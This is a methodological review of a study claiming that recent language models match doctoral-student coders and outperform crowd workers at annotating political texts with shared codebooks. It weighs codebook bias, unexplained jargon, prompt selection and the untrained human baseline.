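Nakamura and colleagues make two claims that are well suited to an audit. They argue that recent models agree with human coders about as closely as the coders agree with each other, and that models agree with those coders more closely than crowd workers do. They published the codebooks and results for all 13 models, and preregistered their plan for the crowd study.

People and models should have the same information, and here they all had the same codebooks. The wording may still have favoured the models, because the researchers drafted much of each codebook with the help of GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested. Models from other developers also did well, so any advantage GPT-5.5 got from reading its own phrasing can't explain the overall result.

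The climate codebook also mentions "P5 states" and "SIDS" without explaining either. Many crowd workers won't know that these are the five permanent members of the Security Council and small island developing states, but a model can probably interpret both terms. On that task, crowd workers agreed with the doctoral students at almost chance level (alpha of 0.02, against 0.36 for the models). Jargon can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was slightly larger on a task about smoking bans, whose codebook has no such abbreviations.

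There is little sign of prompt selection. The main results use the same full template for every model and include the model that did badly. When the researchers varied the prompts, most models changed their answers more often on texts that also divided people. The two main claims don't depend on the revised codebook, which the coders tested on texts they already knew.

The human side of the comparison is weaker. The three coders were the researchers, who knew the hypotheses. They did check their labels against the original human labels from three of the studies, and disagreed with those no more than with each other. They were also untrained, so the comparison has no data on well-prepared people.

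It is hard to calculate how much training would have to help the coders to overturn the result, because the study measures agreement, and more consistent coders would also give the models a clearer standard to match. The coders' alpha was above 0.7 on only three of the 14 tasks. Their low agreement on many tasks makes parity easier to achieve, so matching them is weak evidence of skill.

The comparison with crowd workers used 20 texts per task, half of them chosen because the models disagreed about them. Average agreement with the students was 0.33 for models and 0.20 for crowd workers, and models were ahead on 11 of the 14 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.03 to 0.23. Removing workers who gave the same answer to every text hardly changed the result. The models' lead is probably real for these codebooks, but giving the workers shorter instructions and some practice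 might have narrowed it.

The study supports a narrower version of the first claim, that recent models agree with doctoral students about as closely as the students agree with each other when both use the same codebook and get no training. Nakamura and colleagues go further and conclude that there is little reason to prefer attentive human coders on quality alone. Testing that would require training a team of coders in the usual way and giving the models a written version of what the coders learned.
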